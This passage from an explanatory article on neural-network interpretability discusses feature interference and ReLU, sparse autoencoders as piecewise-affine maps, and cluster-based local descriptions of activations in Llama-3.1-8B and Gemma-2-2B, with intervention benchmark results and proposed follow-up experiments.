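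Interference can also be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied features that tend to occur together, such as the words "December" and "Christmas". Suppose both words have the same direction, with a length of about 0.71. If a text contains both, each word contributes 0.5 to its own reading and 0.5 to the other's, so both readings are exactly 1 without any ReLU. But a text with only "December" gets the same representation as a text with only "Christmas", so the layer has merged them by matrix multiplication alone.

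To test this on real text, Prieto and colleagues recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. They trained networks to compress each list of words and reconstruct it with a ReLU at the output. When the networks compressed each list to 200 numbers, related words formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 numbers but returned when training penalized large weights. In another network, the months formed a circle, with seasonal words such as "Christmas" near the months they usually appear with.

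In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations followed a circle, whether the ReLU network silenced interference depended on how many dimensions it had. With fewer than six, it arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network did. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to silence the negative interference. With 12, each feature got its own direction.

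These networks only had to reproduce their inputs, so we can learn little from them about how layers compute something new. This is the main weakness of the claim that ReLU only removes interference. In the example with an inner class surrounded by an outer one, no direction in the one-dimensional input separates the classes. The ReLUs create such a direction by bending the line, so they aren't removing interference from a class feature that already existed.

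### Directions that depend on the region

Recent work combines both accounts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network trained to rebuild each of a layer's vectors from a few directions in a large dictionary. In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) point out that common sparse autoencoders are themselves piecewise affine. Each set of active dictionary entries defines a region, and the autoencoder applies one affine map there.

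A huge number of regions can have a short description, which weakens the objection that regions are too numerous. For example, if an autoencoder has 1,000 directions and always uses the ten with the largest values, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of active entries, but all are built from the same 1,000 directions.

Budd and colleagues also derived the most accurate piecewise-affine autoencoder for a given division into regions. It gives each region its own centre and principal directions, so the fifth number in one region's code is unrelated to the fifth in another's. Sparse autoencoders give up some accuracy so that their directions can keep the same meaning across regions.

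The regions in this analysis belong to the autoencoder, though, and needn't match those of the network it describes. A feature can also be interpretable without the network having learned it. Budd and colleagues cite an experiment in which Heap and colleagues extracted features from transformers with random weights. An automatic test rated them about as interpretable as features from a trained transformer. Any claim that regions have recognizable meanings needs the same comparison with a random-weight network.

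Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, favoured local descriptions over a shared dictionary. They argue that a complex concept can be scattered over many global directions with nothing to connect them. Their method instead divides a layer's vectors into up to 32,000 overlapping clusters and describes a vector x as

x ≈ μ + Wz.

In this model, μ is the cluster's centre, the columns of W are ten directions along which its vectors vary, and z gives a vector's position along them. The model was fitted to 100 million vectors from each layer studied in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some clusters covered a single word in different contexts, and others covered a broad topic such as film genres. Emotions spanned several neighbouring clusters.

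They then used a benchmark that tests descriptions by changing only the part of a vector that supposedly carries a fact, such as the continent a place belongs to, and checking whether the model's answer changes as expected. The table shows accuracy on held-out data for Gemma-2-2B. In the last row, the fact is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

| Fact to change | Sparse autoencoder | Clusters | Cluster centres only | Supervised search |
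|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |

Cluster centres alone were enough for facts about places, but the answer's position depended on directions within the clusters. The supervised search, which looks for the best subspace for each fact, did better than the clusters in three of the four cases. In Llama, the clusters outperformed the sparse autoencoder on all four facts.

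Shafran and colleagues also steered the models' text towards a topic by moving vectors towards the centres. In most settings this worked better than adding directions from sparse autoencoders, although a plain instruction in the prompt worked better still.

These results support dividing the space of representations into regions, but not necessarily the regions that Black and colleagues proposed. Shafran and colleagues' clusters reflect where vectors are common, while the boundaries between activation patterns lie where units switch on or off. Researchers could test whether the two are related by comparing the derivative matrices of the later layers at pairs of vectors. If the clusters reflect how the model computes, then among pairs that are equally far apart, these matrices should be more alike within a cluster than between clusters. Repeating the comparison in an untrained model would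 show how much of the similarity comes from learning.

Researchers could compare regions and directions directly by using each description, with the same number of parameters, to predict how interventions affect new inputs. If one shared list of directions predicted these effects as well as region-specific maps did, regions would add little to the explanation. If adding the same direction had clearly different effects in different regions, within the normal range of activations, a global list of directions would be incomplete.
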